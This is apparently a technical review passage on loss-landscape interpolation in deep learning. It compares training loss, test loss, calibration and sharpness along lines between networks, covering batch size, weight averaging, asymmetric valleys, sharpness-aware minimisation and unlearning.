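| α | s | Training loss | Test loss | Test error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.327 | 10% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.079 | 0.329 | 10% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.049 | 0.349 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.030 | 0.380 | 10% | 97% |
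| 1 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 10% | 98% |

The last column is the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted class. The test loss is lowest when e^(2s) = 9, or s ≈ 1.10. At that scale, the classifier is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and further scaling makes it overconfident.

The training loss and test loss disagree on all three checks. The training loss is lower at B than at A and lowest at α = 1, while the test loss is lower at A and lowest at about α = 0.1. Their rank correlation over the six rows is −0.94. The test error is 10% everywhere, because scaling all the scores never changes which one is highest, so it can't rank the points. If the scaling continued past B, the training loss would approach zero and the test loss would grow without limit, but the test error would not change.

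### Why loss and error part in real networks

Real training has a similar effect. The cross-entropy loss on an example, −ln p, reaches zero only at p = 1, which would need infinitely large differences between the logits. As *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) explains, minimising cross-entropy therefore keeps pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1 even after the network classifies every training example correctly.

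*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) shows the process in a ResNet-50 by sorting its training predictions into 25 bins by confidence at several stages of training. The network had reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 300, but some examples still moved from lower bins into the highest one between epochs 300 and 350.

Higher confidence is harmless on training examples that the network gets right, but it is harmful on test examples that the network gets wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. In an example from *ESD* (2023), the ECE approached zero on the training data during training but rose on the test data.

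The test loss can even rise while the test error falls. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports such a case from Guo and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Test loss and test error both dropped sharply at epoch 250, when the learning rate was cut. The test loss then rose for the rest of training, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues concluded that overfitting in such networks appears in the probabilities rather than in the classifications. The textbook adds that the error also shows a little overfitting, rising one or two points after epoch 250.

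The effect in these learning curves also occurs on straight lines. Kiss and colleagues compared the logits of a trained network with those of a nearby mixture and found that the mixture's logits are, to a first approximation, a constant multiple of the network's. The scaling example is therefore a reasonable model of the loss near an endpoint.

Rescaling the logits does not explain changes in the error, because multiplying them all by the same positive constant cannot change a prediction. In the same experiment, the mixture changed the prediction for about 120 of the 10,000 test pictures, and in about 111 of these cases the new prediction was the class that the network had ranked second. Kiss and colleagues also added random noise to the rescaled logits, but this did not reproduce the gain in accuracy.

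Loss, error and calibration can also improve together. Kiss and colleagues' fully trained networks averaged 94.95% test accuracy, a test loss of 0.235 and an ECE of 3.3%, while mixtures near the endpoints reached 95.16%, 0.222 and 3.1%. The gains were larger for networks saved after 60 epochs, where accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.3%, loss fell from 0.309 to 0.259 and ECE halved from 2.8% to 1.4%.

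### Training and test curves on the line from an untrained network

Lucas and colleagues mainly studied the training loss between an untrained and a trained network, but they also plotted the test loss on the same lines in an appendix. For autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input images, the test loss closely followed the training loss, both for a network whose training loss fell along the whole line and for one whose training loss rose along part of it.

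In MNIST classifiers, by contrast, the test loss followed the training loss for most of the line, then rose towards the trained end, where the training loss stayed small. The test accuracy remained the same. Lucas and colleagues attribute the rise to overconfidence, since each mistake adds more to the loss as the network becomes more certain. They found the same tendency in ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

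The training and test losses rank the endpoints alike, because an untrained network is far worse than a trained one on both. Their minima fall at different points on the line, and their rank correlation is high but below 1. They differ only in the last stretch of the line, which is also the only stretch where the networks are good enough to be useful. The rank correlation over the whole line can therefore be high even when the two losses rank the useful networks differently. It helps to recalculate it using only the points whose test error is close to the best.

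Lucas and colleagues mention the late rise as one reason for concentrating on the training loss. That is sensible because they were studying optimisation, but a study of generalisation also needs the test curves.

An earlier paper, *Exploring loss function topology with cyclical learning rates* (2017), made a similar comparison by plotting training and test loss on the line between a ResNet after 10,000 iterations and the same ResNet after 25,000. It also interpolated between two solutions that the network reached after 40,000 and 60,000 iterations under a learning rate that repeatedly rose and fell, and found a peak between them. The paper concluded that mixing two solutions can act as regularisation, and noted that Goodfellow and colleagues had plotted the same effect without commenting on it.

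### How overfitting can hide a barrier

Overconfidence can also hide a barrier between two trained networks. Hepburn and colleagues report two cases, both with fully connected networks that have three hidden layers and were trained on CIFAR-10.

The first case follows their usual design, in which two copies of a network share their initial weights and random choices but learn from different halves of the training images. The networks had no batch normalisation and were trained with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.001. Over five repetitions, the test loss had no barrier, yet the mixtures were on average 16.2 percentage points less accurate than the endpoints. The plotted loss looked like a single smooth basin, which researchers usually take as a sign that two networks lie in the same basin and have linear mode connectivity, meaning no significant barrier between them.

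Hepburn and colleagues measure accuracy at the peak of the loss curve, or at its lowest point if there is no barrier. The 16-point drop therefore occurred at the mixture with the lowest test loss.

They attribute the result to overfitting, which was also visible in the learning curves. For example, suppose an endpoint gets half of the test pictures right with a loss of 0.01 each, and assigns a probability of only 0.002 to the correct class on the rest, with a loss of 6.21 each. Its average loss is 3.11. A network that has learned nothing and gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a lower loss of ln 10, or 2.30. A mixture can lose much of what the endpoints learned and still have a lower test loss than either, because it is less confident when it is wrong.

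The results for other settings support this reading. All the networks in the table have three hidden layers and were trained with a learning rate of 0.001. The copies were trained on different halves of CIFAR-10.

| Batch size | Batch normalisation | Test-loss barrier | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | 0.0 | −16.2 |
| 32 | Yes | 0.61 | −18.2 |
| 1,024 | No | 1.01 | −2.9 |
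| 1,024 | Yes | 1.09 | −5.3 |

With batch normalisation, the networks trained in batches of 32 overfit less and ended with a lower loss. Their accuracy fell about as much along the line as it did without batch normalisation, but the loss had a clear barrier. Hepburn and colleagues take this as evidence that the copies trained without batch normalisation had also reached different minima. The evidence is indirect, because batch normalisation changes the loss surface, but it fits the drop in accuracy.

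The table also shows that barrier height can mislead in the other direction. Among the networks without batch normalisation, the pair trained in batches of 1,024 had a test-loss barrier of 1.01 and lost 2.9 points, while the pair trained in batches of 32 had no barrier and lost 16.2. Ranking the two pairs by barrier height would put them in the wrong order.

In the second case, the two networks learned from the same half of the training data but started from different initial weights and saw the images in different orders. Hepburn and colleagues evaluated the mixtures on both training and test data. The training loss had a clear barrier, and training accuracy dropped by about 80%. The test loss was higher than the training loss all along the line, but it was flat where the training loss had its barrier.

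Their explanation is that mixing the two networks undoes some of the overfitting, which lowers the test loss and roughly cancels the increase caused by the mixtures' poor fit. The endpoints already have low training loss, so no similar drop offsets the barrier on the training data. A flat test-loss curve between two overfit networks is therefore not evidence that they are connected, and a study of connectivity should also plot the training loss and the accuracy.

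### Lines between networks trained on different objectives

A direct way to test a training objective is to train the same network once on each of two objectives, then plot both objectives and the test error on the line between the two solutions. Most published experiments do only part of this.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, come close with language models that have to forget part of what they learned. Their simplest training objective combines two data sets:

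−(loss on the text to forget) + c × (loss on the text to keep)

Minimising it raises the loss on the first set and lowers it on the second. The test measure is a score that combines how much of the unwanted text the model can still produce, F, with how much of the wanted text it can produce, K:

100 × √(F² + (1 − K)²)

Both F and K run from 0 to 1, and a lower score is better. A model with F = 0.1 and K = 0.8 scores 22.4.

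Yang and colleagues plotted the training loss and two versions of this score over flat two-dimensional slices of parameter space that contain the original model and several unlearned ones. The training loss changed steadily in one direction, while both scores improved and then worsened, so the training loss could not show when to stop. The two scores largely agreed on where the best models were, and the best point often lay between the trained models.

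They also give a mathematical account of the line itself. Let α = 0 be the original model and α = 1 the unlearned one, let Δ be the change that training made to the parameters, and let u be the change that would have led to an ideal model. If the squared test score is a quadratic function of the parameters in this region, it is lowest on the line at

α* = ⟨Δ, u⟩ / ⟨Δ, Δ⟩

The brackets stand for an inner product that gives more weight to directions in which the score changes faster. If training went in exactly the right direction but 25% too far, then α* = 1/1.25 = 0.8. The training loss can keep falling up to α = 1 and beyond, so the lowest points are at different values of α.

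The endpoints also swap ranks if training overshot far enough. A quadratic curve is symmetric about its lowest point, at α*, so the unlearned model scores worse than the original only if α* is below 0.5. If α* is between 0.5 and 1, the training loss ranks the endpoints correctly but does not identify the best model, which lies between them. This account holds only where the quadratic approximation does, and Yang and colleagues note that the approximation fails for models whose abilities have collapsed.

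This check takes little time compared with training. For the smallest model in their experiments, one training run took about 10 minutes and evaluating a single score took about 0.05 minutes, so evaluating that score at 25 points along the line takes just over a minute.

Another pair of objectives comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which minimises the highest loss within a small distance of the current parameters instead of the loss at those parameters. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) compared endpoints from ordinary training and from SAM, all with zero training error. It measured sharpness as the largest rise in training loss within a given distance. For the same batch size, sharpness ranked the methods correctly.

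Across batch sizes, lower sharpness did not reliably mean lower test error. A SAM network trained in batches of 1,024 was less sharp than an ordinary network trained in batches of 128, but its test error was higher (6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10, and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100). No choice of distance ranked all the networks correctly. Sharpness therefore failed the first check, which needed no interpolation. The measured values also differed greatly depending on whether batch normalisation used training-time or test-time statistics, which matters when plotting sharpness along a line. Andriushchenko and Flammarion avoided this problem by using group normalisation, which does not depend on the batch.

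A network trained to minimize a loss does not necessarily achieve the lowest value of that loss on test data. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) reports an example with classifiers that detect pneumonia and other chest conditions. Some were trained with a loss that gave extra weight to the condition, and others with the ordinary unweighted loss. The unweighted classifiers' predictions were then adjusted with a formula that accounts for the weights. On test data, the adjusted classifiers consistently had a lower weighted loss than the classifiers trained with the weighted loss.

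*AlphaWiSE* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that match images, sounds and texts. It fitted the interpolation coefficients on one search task at a time and tested each resulting mixture on all the tasks. The mixture fitted to find texts from sounds was the best at finding texts from images, ahead of the mixture fitted for that task. Each objective therefore needs one curve on the data used for training or fitting and another on held-out data.

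For language models, the rival objective may reflect how people will use the model. If a model may try a problem N times, the relevant objective is the chance that at least one attempt is right, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of success in one attempt. With 16 attempts, p = 0.3 already gives 99.7%, so raising p further adds almost nothing. A model that puts 99% on a wrong answer and 1% on the right one succeeds 15% of the time, but raising the right answer's share to 10% increases that to 81%.

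*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on mathematics problems with cross-entropy made it overconfident, which lowered its success rate over N attempts. Near the end of the first pass over the data, further training on the easiest problems made the results worse. An objective that took the number of attempts into account affected confidence much less. It would be natural to run the three checks along the line between the two resulting models, with the success rate for several values of N as extra curves.

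Some interpolation studies plot only one measure, so they cannot check whether different losses agree. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) interpolates between language models trained by evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the parameters, and models trained by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Accuracy showed no significant drop at the five values of α plotted, and mixtures often matched or beat the endpoints. The paper concludes that the two solutions lie in the same loss basin, but the plot supports only the narrower claim that accuracy stays high at those five points. It cannot show whether either method's training objective also stays level, or whether that objective would rank the mixtures as accuracy does.

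### What disagreement and agreement establish

A single pair of networks on the line refutes the claim that a lower training objective always means better test performance if the network with the lower objective performs worse on test data. The difference has to be larger than the measurement noise, it should recur with other random seeds, and it must not come from faulty normalisation statistics.

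A disagreement refutes only a strong claim, and the objective may still be a good guide for most pairs of networks. It also applies only to the measures compared. In the scaling example, the training loss is a bad guide to the test loss, but following it does not worsen the test error. If the measures disagree about the endpoints, the objective misjudges networks that training produces. If they disagree only about points in between, this affects people who average or interpolate networks, but training may never come near those points.

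Agreement between the losses proves much less than disagreement, because the line covers almost none of the parameter space. Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y, a training loss of x² + y² and a test loss of x² + (y − 1)². On the line from (1, 0) to (0, 0), the training loss is x² and the test loss is x² + 1. Both fall all the way to (0, 0), so they agree on which endpoint is better and where the lowest point is, and their rank correlation is exactly 1. But the test loss is lowest at (0, 1), off the line, where the training loss is 1, the same as at (1, 0).

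Two losses can also agree because one endpoint is a poor network. Any two curves that fall all the way along a line have a rank correlation of 1, so a line from an untrained network to a trained one is a weak test. A line between two networks that both perform well is a stronger test. If the curves agree on many such lines, with different seeds and training methods, that supports the claim that the objective tracks test performance but does not prove it.

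### Choosing α on the test set

The lowest point of a test curve shows where the measures disagree, but the test result there overstates how well the interpolated network performs, as it did for the unaligned networks in the previous section. One reason is that the search usually includes the endpoint among the candidates, so the best result can never be worse than the endpoint's. A gain can therefore appear even when no interpolated network is truly better.

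Kiss and colleagues ran controls that show the size of this effect. They moved a network in three directions: towards an aligned second network, towards a random point at the same distance, and towards a copy of the second network with the direction of change reversed for about half of the weights, chosen at random. The table gives the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points, for ResNet-20 networks sixteen times the usual width.

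| Direction | α fixed in advance | α chosen on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned second network | +0.181 | +0.227 |
| Random point | −0.002 | +0.031 |
| Second network with reversed changes | −0.077 | +0.028 |

Choosing α on the test set made all three directions seem to help, though only the aligned network gave a real improvement. This bias is small, about 0.03 to 0.1 points, but many reported gains from mixing networks are also small.

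Kiss and colleagues split the held-out data in their later experiments, which removes this bias and also helps with the second check. If test error is lowest at α = 0.6 on one half and at α = 0.9 on the other, the curve is too flat or too noisy to show where the best network lies, and a gap of that size between the training and test minima means little.

Yang and colleagues automate the search for α by repeatedly narrowing the interval that seems to contain the best point, keeping the best model found so far. The result is guaranteed to be at least as good as both endpoints only on the data that guided the search. The narrowing also relies on the curve having a single dip. If the curve has two, as some of Hepburn and colleagues' loss curves do, the search may settle in the shallower one, and a plot of the full grid will show the mistake.

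## When the lowest training loss and the lowest test error lie apart

Two training methods can bring the same network to nearly the same training loss but different test errors. Measuring both along the line between the two solutions shows where each is lowest and how steeply the loss rises around each solution. Many researchers have attributed the difference in test error to this steepness, or sharpness.

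### Small and large batches

A large batch lets many processors share the work of each SGD step, but networks trained with large batches often do worse on test data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) investigated why in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set, and repeated every run five times from new starting weights.

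For each network, the plots interpolate between one randomly chosen pair of solutions, with the small-batch solution at α = 0 and the large-batch solution at α = 1. They show loss and accuracy on training and test data from α = −1 to α = 2, which covers both sides of each solution. The large-batch solutions looked "strikingly sharper", meaning the loss climbed much faster around them.

A line shows only one direction, so Keskar and colleagues also computed a sharpness score. They let every weight w move by up to ε(|w| + 1), searched for the highest training loss L_max within that range, and calculated

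100 × (L_max − L) / (1 + L)

where L is the loss at the solution. If L is near zero, a score of 205 means that the loss can reach about 2.05. The table gives their averages for ε = 0.001.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 311 |
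| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Small-batch training gave better test accuracy than large-batch training in all six cases, though both reached high training accuracy. On MNIST the large-batch networks had higher training accuracy (99.92% against 99.66%), so selecting the endpoint by training accuracy would pick the one with lower test accuracy.

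Keskar and colleagues' explanation is that the test loss looks like the training loss moved slightly sideways. A small sideways move hardly changes the loss at the bottom of a wide valley but raises it a lot in a narrow one. Small batches give noisy gradients, and the noise knocks the optimiser out of narrow valleys. They did not see test accuracy peak and then decline during training, so they reject overfitting in that sense as the cause. Stopping earlier would therefore not have closed the gap.

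The steepness was also confined to about 5% of the dimensions of parameter space in their example. In most other directions, the large-batch solutions were fairly flat.

### Rescaling changes sharpness but not the function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that one can change a network's sharpness without changing what it computes. Their argument uses the ReLU function, max(0, z), which many networks apply at each hidden unit. For any positive c, max(0, cz) = c max(0, z), so multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by c and dividing the weights out of it by c leaves the network's output unchanged.

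The network y = w₂ max(0, w₁x) has two weights and one training example, with input 1 and target 1. When w₁ is positive, the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². Network A has weights (1, 1). Network B is A with w₁ multiplied by c = 10 and w₂ divided by c, which gives (10, 0.1).

| | A: (1, 1) | B: (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for input x | max(0, x) | max(0, x) |
| Training loss | 0 | 0 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ | 0.01 | 1 |
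| Curvature in the steepest direction | 4 | 200.02 |

The curvature in the last row is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At any solution of this small problem it equals 2(w₁² + w₂²), so it grows without limit as c grows. A and B have the same loss on any test set, but the curvature at B is fifty times as large.

The loss along the line between A and B is (8.1α(1 − α))², which is 0 at both ends and 4.1 in the middle. This curve is symmetric, so it does not show the difference between A and B. Both endpoints look equally steep because the line happens to cross B's valley at an angle to the valley's steepest direction.

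Dinh and colleagues prove that, for any solution with a non-zero Hessian in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling the weights can give an equivalent solution whose largest curvature exceeds any chosen number. This refutes the idea that sharpness by itself makes a network generalise badly, but it does not show that SGD ever reaches such rescaled networks. The rescaling also does not work against one of Keskar's measures, which varies the weights only within a random 100-dimensional slice of parameter space. By that measure, the deep CIFAR-10 network scored 0.95 when trained with small batches and 25.09 with large ones. Dinh and colleagues could manipulate this measure only by changing how the network stores its weights.

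In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) found that weight scale also distorts the loss curve between solutions that SGD actually finds. They trained a nine-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and 8,192, then interpolated between the two solutions as Keskar and colleagues had done. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution sat in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one. With weight decay, the large-batch solution looked considerably flatter than the small-batch one. Small batches gave the lower test error in every experiment.

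The reversal comes from the size of the weights. Small-batch training makes more updates per epoch, so weight decay shrinks the weights more often. The network had batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's signal, so the filter's overall size does not affect the output. Size still affects the plot, because a step of 0.1 in α moves the weights by the same distance at both ends of the line. Moving a distance of 4 changes a weight vector of length 10 by 40% but one of length 40 by only 10%, so the network with the smaller weights looks sharper.

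Li and colleagues interpolated the stored normalisation statistics along with the weights, so the loss along these lines is unreliable away from the endpoints. Their histograms of the weights independently support the explanation.

They then plotted the loss around each solution separately, along random directions, and scaled each filter's part of the direction to the length of that filter's weights. With this filter normalisation, the large-batch solutions were still sharper and had higher test error, but the difference in sharpness was much more subtle. Part of Keskar's pattern therefore remains after correcting for scale. Large batches do not always lead to higher test error, though. Several groups matched small-batch results by adjusting the learning rate or training for longer, and He and colleagues review their work in the paper discussed below.

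### Averaged weights

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) studied a line whose endpoints lie in the same valley, in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. One endpoint comes from ordinary SGD with a learning rate that falls towards the end. The other comes from stochastic weight averaging (SWA):

1. Train with ordinary SGD for about 75% of the usual number of epochs.
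2. Continue with a constant, fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around the valley. A rate that repeatedly falls and jumps back up also works.
3. Save the weights at the end of each epoch or learning-rate cycle, and average all the saved copies.
4. Recompute the batch normalisation statistics with one pass over the training data.

Izmailov and colleagues put SWA at α = 0 and SGD at α = 1, and plotted the training objective (cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights) and the test error for two networks on CIFAR-100. The two curves had similar shapes but were shifted sideways from each other, so the lowest training objective was far from the lowest test error. The SGD solution had a slightly lower training objective than SWA, but its test error was about 1.5 percentage points higher for the ResNet-164. One sentence in the paper mistakenly gives SGD the lower test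 error, but the accuracy table and the rest of the text show that SWA is better.

The table converts their accuracies, averaged over three runs, to test errors.

| Network on CIFAR-100 | SGD | SWA, same number of epochs | SWA, 1.5 times as many epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 27.45% | 26.09% | 25.73% |
| ResNet-164 | 21.51% | 20.23% | 19.65% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 19.18% | 18.54% | 17.85% |

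The training objective therefore fails the simplest agreement check, since it ranks the endpoints in the wrong order. The line also shows that SGD stopped near the edge of a wide flat region, with a very steep rise in training loss just beyond it, while SWA lies further inside the region.

Moving from the SGD solution towards the SWA solution lowers the test error. Izmailov and colleagues also moved away from the SGD solution along ten random directions, and the test error rose every time, which alone could suggest that SGD had found the best point in its neighbourhood. In a space with millions of dimensions, ten random directions are very unlikely to come close to the useful one, and a second trained network is a practical way to find it.

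Their plot compares training loss with test error, so the offset between the curves reflects differences in both the data and the measure. Comparing training loss with test loss isolates the effect of the data.

### Asymmetric valleys

He, Huang and Yuan (2019) made that comparison in *Asymmetric Valleys* and proposed a theory of why the averaged solution does better. In an asymmetric direction, the loss rises slowly on one side of a solution and quickly on the other. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, they found a direction in which one side was at least 7.5 times as steep as the other at distances between 1.2 and 2.5 from the solution. They tested three architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five runs each, and always found a direction in which the ratio of slopes was above 2. They found these directions by drawing random ones with all-positive components. Random directions with mixed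 signs were usually not asymmetric.

The theory makes two assumptions. The first, random shift, is that near the solution the loss on new data has the same shape as the training loss but is shifted, with a shift either way equally likely in each dimension. The second, local asymmetry, is that if the loss is asymmetric along a direction at the solution, it is also asymmetric along that direction at nearby points, with the steep side the same.

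As a one-dimensional example, let x be the position along an asymmetric direction, with the training minimum at 0. The training loss is x on the gentle side, to the right of 0, and −10x on the steep side, to the left. The test loss has the same shape, but its minimum is at +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability.

| x | Training loss | Test loss, minimum at +0.5 | Test loss, minimum at −0.5 | Expected test loss |
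|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The training minimum is a poor choice because half the time it lies on the steep slope of the test loss. Moving 0.5 towards the gentle side raises the test loss by 0.5 if the test minimum is at −0.5, and lowers it by 5 if the test minimum is at +0.5. The expected test loss falls from 2.75 to 0.5, and moving further raises it again. The gain comes entirely from the asymmetry, because if both sides had slope 10, the expected test loss would be 5 at both x = 0 and x = 0.5.

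He and colleagues prove a general version. Let p be the gentle slope, cp the steep one, l the distance moved towards the gentle side and ξ the largest remaining mismatch between the two losses after the shift. Within limits on l, the expected test loss falls by at least

(c − 1)lp/2 − 2ξ

In the example this is 9 × 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 2.25, the difference between 2.75 and 0.5. The gains add up over several perpendicular directions. In a single direction the move makes things worse half the time, but over many directions the large improvements should outweigh the small setbacks.

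To check the random shift, He and colleagues compared the training and test loss of the ResNet-110 along one asymmetric direction. Moving the test curve sideways by 0.4 reduced the largest gap between the curves from 0.223 to 0.034. To check local asymmetry, they started from 100 random points near a solution and found almost the same lopsided curve each time. These measurements are evidence of a shift, but they do not show that it is equally likely to go either way, which the calculation requires.

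Averaging saved copies of the weights moves the solution to the gentle side of the minimum, even when we don't know which side that is. SGD with a moderate learning rate jumps back and forth across the minimum. On the steep side, the large gradient quickly pushes it back across, while on the gentle side it needs many small steps to return. Most of the saved copies therefore come from the gentle side, and so their average lies there too.

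He and colleagues then ran SWA and continued from its solution with ordinary SGD at a small learning rate. The line between the two solutions had no barrier, and SWA lay on the gentle side with a higher training loss and a lower test loss. They report these accuracies for CIFAR-100:

| Network | Training accuracy, SWA | Training accuracy, after further SGD | Test accuracy, SWA | Test accuracy, after further SGD |
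|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 94.98% | 97.52% | 78.94% | 78.29% |
| ResNet-164 | 97.48% | 99.12% | 80.69% | 76.56% |
| DenseNet-100 | 99.84% | 99.87% | 72.29% | 71.46% |

The extra training improved the fit to the training data but worsened the test results for all three networks. The interpolation shows that the optimiser overfitted by moving down the gentle slope towards the training minimum and away from the better test result.

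They offer a similar account of small batches. They trained a ResNet-164 with batches of 128 for 200 epochs, then with batches of 32 for another 80. The small-batch solution had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy, and there was no barrier on the line between the two solutions. They conclude that small batches find a better place in the same valley rather than a wider valley. But the experiment is a weak test of Keskar's claim. The small-batch run started from the other run's solution, so it is not surprising that both ended up in one valley. Both batch sizes also fall within the range of 32 to 512 that Keskar and colleagues count as small.

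More generally, plots along random directions can mislead. They made the small-batch solution seem to lie in a wider minimum than the other solution, although both were in the same valley. The valley looks wider when plotted around a point farther from its steep side.

Batch normalisation may cause much of the asymmetry. When He and colleagues changed only the batch normalisation parameters, the loss was flat on one side and steep on the other, while changing only the other parameters made it steep on both sides. Averaging just the batch normalisation parameters, 1.41% of the total in a ResNet-110, improved test accuracy more than averaging an equal number of other parameters. He and colleagues call these results preliminary, and *Exploring and Exploiting the Asymmetric Valley of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) still described asymmetric valleys as not having been systematically studied.

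A shift also appears between solutions in different valleys. *Exploring loss function topology with cyclical learning rates* interpolated between solutions from successive learning-rate cycles. On every line, the training loss was lowest at α = 0 and α = 1, while the minima of the test loss lay slightly towards the centre. If the shifts were equally likely to go either way, some test minima would fall outside the segment, so random shifts alone probably do not explain the pattern. The lower confidence of interpolated networks may be part of the cause, though test accuracy can also peak near the endpoints.

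### Lines to sharpness-aware solutions

If flat solutions were better, training could aim for them directly, as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) tries to do. Each step computes the gradient g at the weights θ, moves temporarily uphill by a distance ρ to θ + ρg/‖g‖, computes the gradient there, and uses that second gradient to update the original weights θ. A step therefore takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

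In *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022) interpolated linearly between SAM or SWA solutions and ordinary ones. They used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a graph network that summarises Python code. All runs for a task started from the same weights. The SAM or SWA solution was at α = 0 and the ordinary one at α = 1, and the plots ran from α = −1 to α = 1.5.

The line from the ordinary solution to the SWA solution had no barrier, and the ordinary solution again lay close to a steep rise. The line to the SAM solution had a high barrier, so Kaddour and colleagues conclude that SAM reaches a different basin. But a different batch order can be enough to separate two ordinary runs that share their starting weights, so the barrier alone does not show that SAM is biased toward a special kind of basin. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion continued training with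 SAM after ordinary training had finished, the new solutions stayed linearly connected to the ordinary ones, in the same asymmetric basin. Whether SAM reaches another basin therefore seems to depend on when it starts.

SAM's solutions were also not in the middle of a flat region. Along the line, the loss at α = 0.1 was about twice the loss at α = −0.1, whereas the two were about equal around SWA's solutions. Yet SAM's solutions were flatter than SWA's as measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue. On the image task, this eigenvalue was about 2.5 times as large for the ordinary solution as for SAM's or SWA's. A solution with low curvature can therefore still lie near a steep side, which a single sharpness number doesn't show.

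Kaddour and colleagues then averaged the weights that SAM passed through. The average was in a flatter region, and the ordinary solution's largest eigenvalue was about 5.75 times as large as that of the average. On the image task, the average also had the lowest test loss and highest test accuracy on the lines they plotted.

On the code task, SAM's solution had a much higher training loss than the ordinary solution and a slightly higher test loss, but a better F1 score, which combines the share of produced words that are correct with the share of correct words that are produced. On the line through SWA, mixtures with α below 0 had better training loss and accuracy than SWA but worse test loss and accuracy.

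### Does sharpness predict test performance?

Flatter solutions do not always do better on test data, but researchers still disagree about whether a corrected measure of sharpness can predict test performance among similar networks.

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) gives the clearest refutation of the idea that flat minima generalize better. It studies smooth convex problems, which are much simpler than neural networks, and counts a solution as flat only if the training loss is exactly zero everywhere within some distance of it. Even under this very strict definition, the paper constructs a problem in which a flat solution has a large loss on new data, while a sharp solution does as well as possible. Flatness is therefore an unreliable guide to generalization for reasons beyond weight rescaling, since the two solutions here behave differently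 on new data.

They also prove that SAM can converge to a sharp solution, and that it can do badly on new data in settings where ordinary gradient descent does well. These are constructed cases, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) measured the sharpness of trained image classifiers in three ways, two of which do not change under Dinh's rescaling. Networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation or SAM were often sharper than networks trained without any of these, but they were more accurate on test data and better calibrated. Among the unregularised networks, flatter ones had smaller gaps between training and test performance, but this pattern disappeared among networks trained with both augmentation and SAM. A correlation within one group can therefore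 vanish or reverse in a comparison between groups, and interpolating between networks trained by two methods makes this kind of comparison.

SAM's practical success does not settle the matter. *SAM-on-the-Curve* reports that SAM gave a ResNet-18 better test accuracy than SGD on CIFAR-10 at a similar training accuracy of about 89%. It takes this as confirmation that SAM finds flatter minima, but the comparison measured accuracy, not flatness. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that penalising a quantity during training can help even if the quantity is a poor guide for ranking finished networks.

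Both sides cite the same large experiment, in which Jiang and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 predictors on over 10,000 networks. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) emphasises that sharpness measures performed best. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that two measures combining sharpness with the size of the weights scored only 0.360 and 0.398, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true ranking. Both descriptions can be true, because the best predictors tested may still be weak.

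Cheng and colleagues' own results are more favourable to sharpness, provided it is combined with a measure of complexity, such as the length of the weight vector. They trained many versions of each network with different settings and compared them in pairs. When one network was both less sharp and less complex than the other, they checked whether it also had a smaller gap between test and training loss. The error rate is the share of these pairs in which it did not, and a useless predictor would have an error rate of about 50%.

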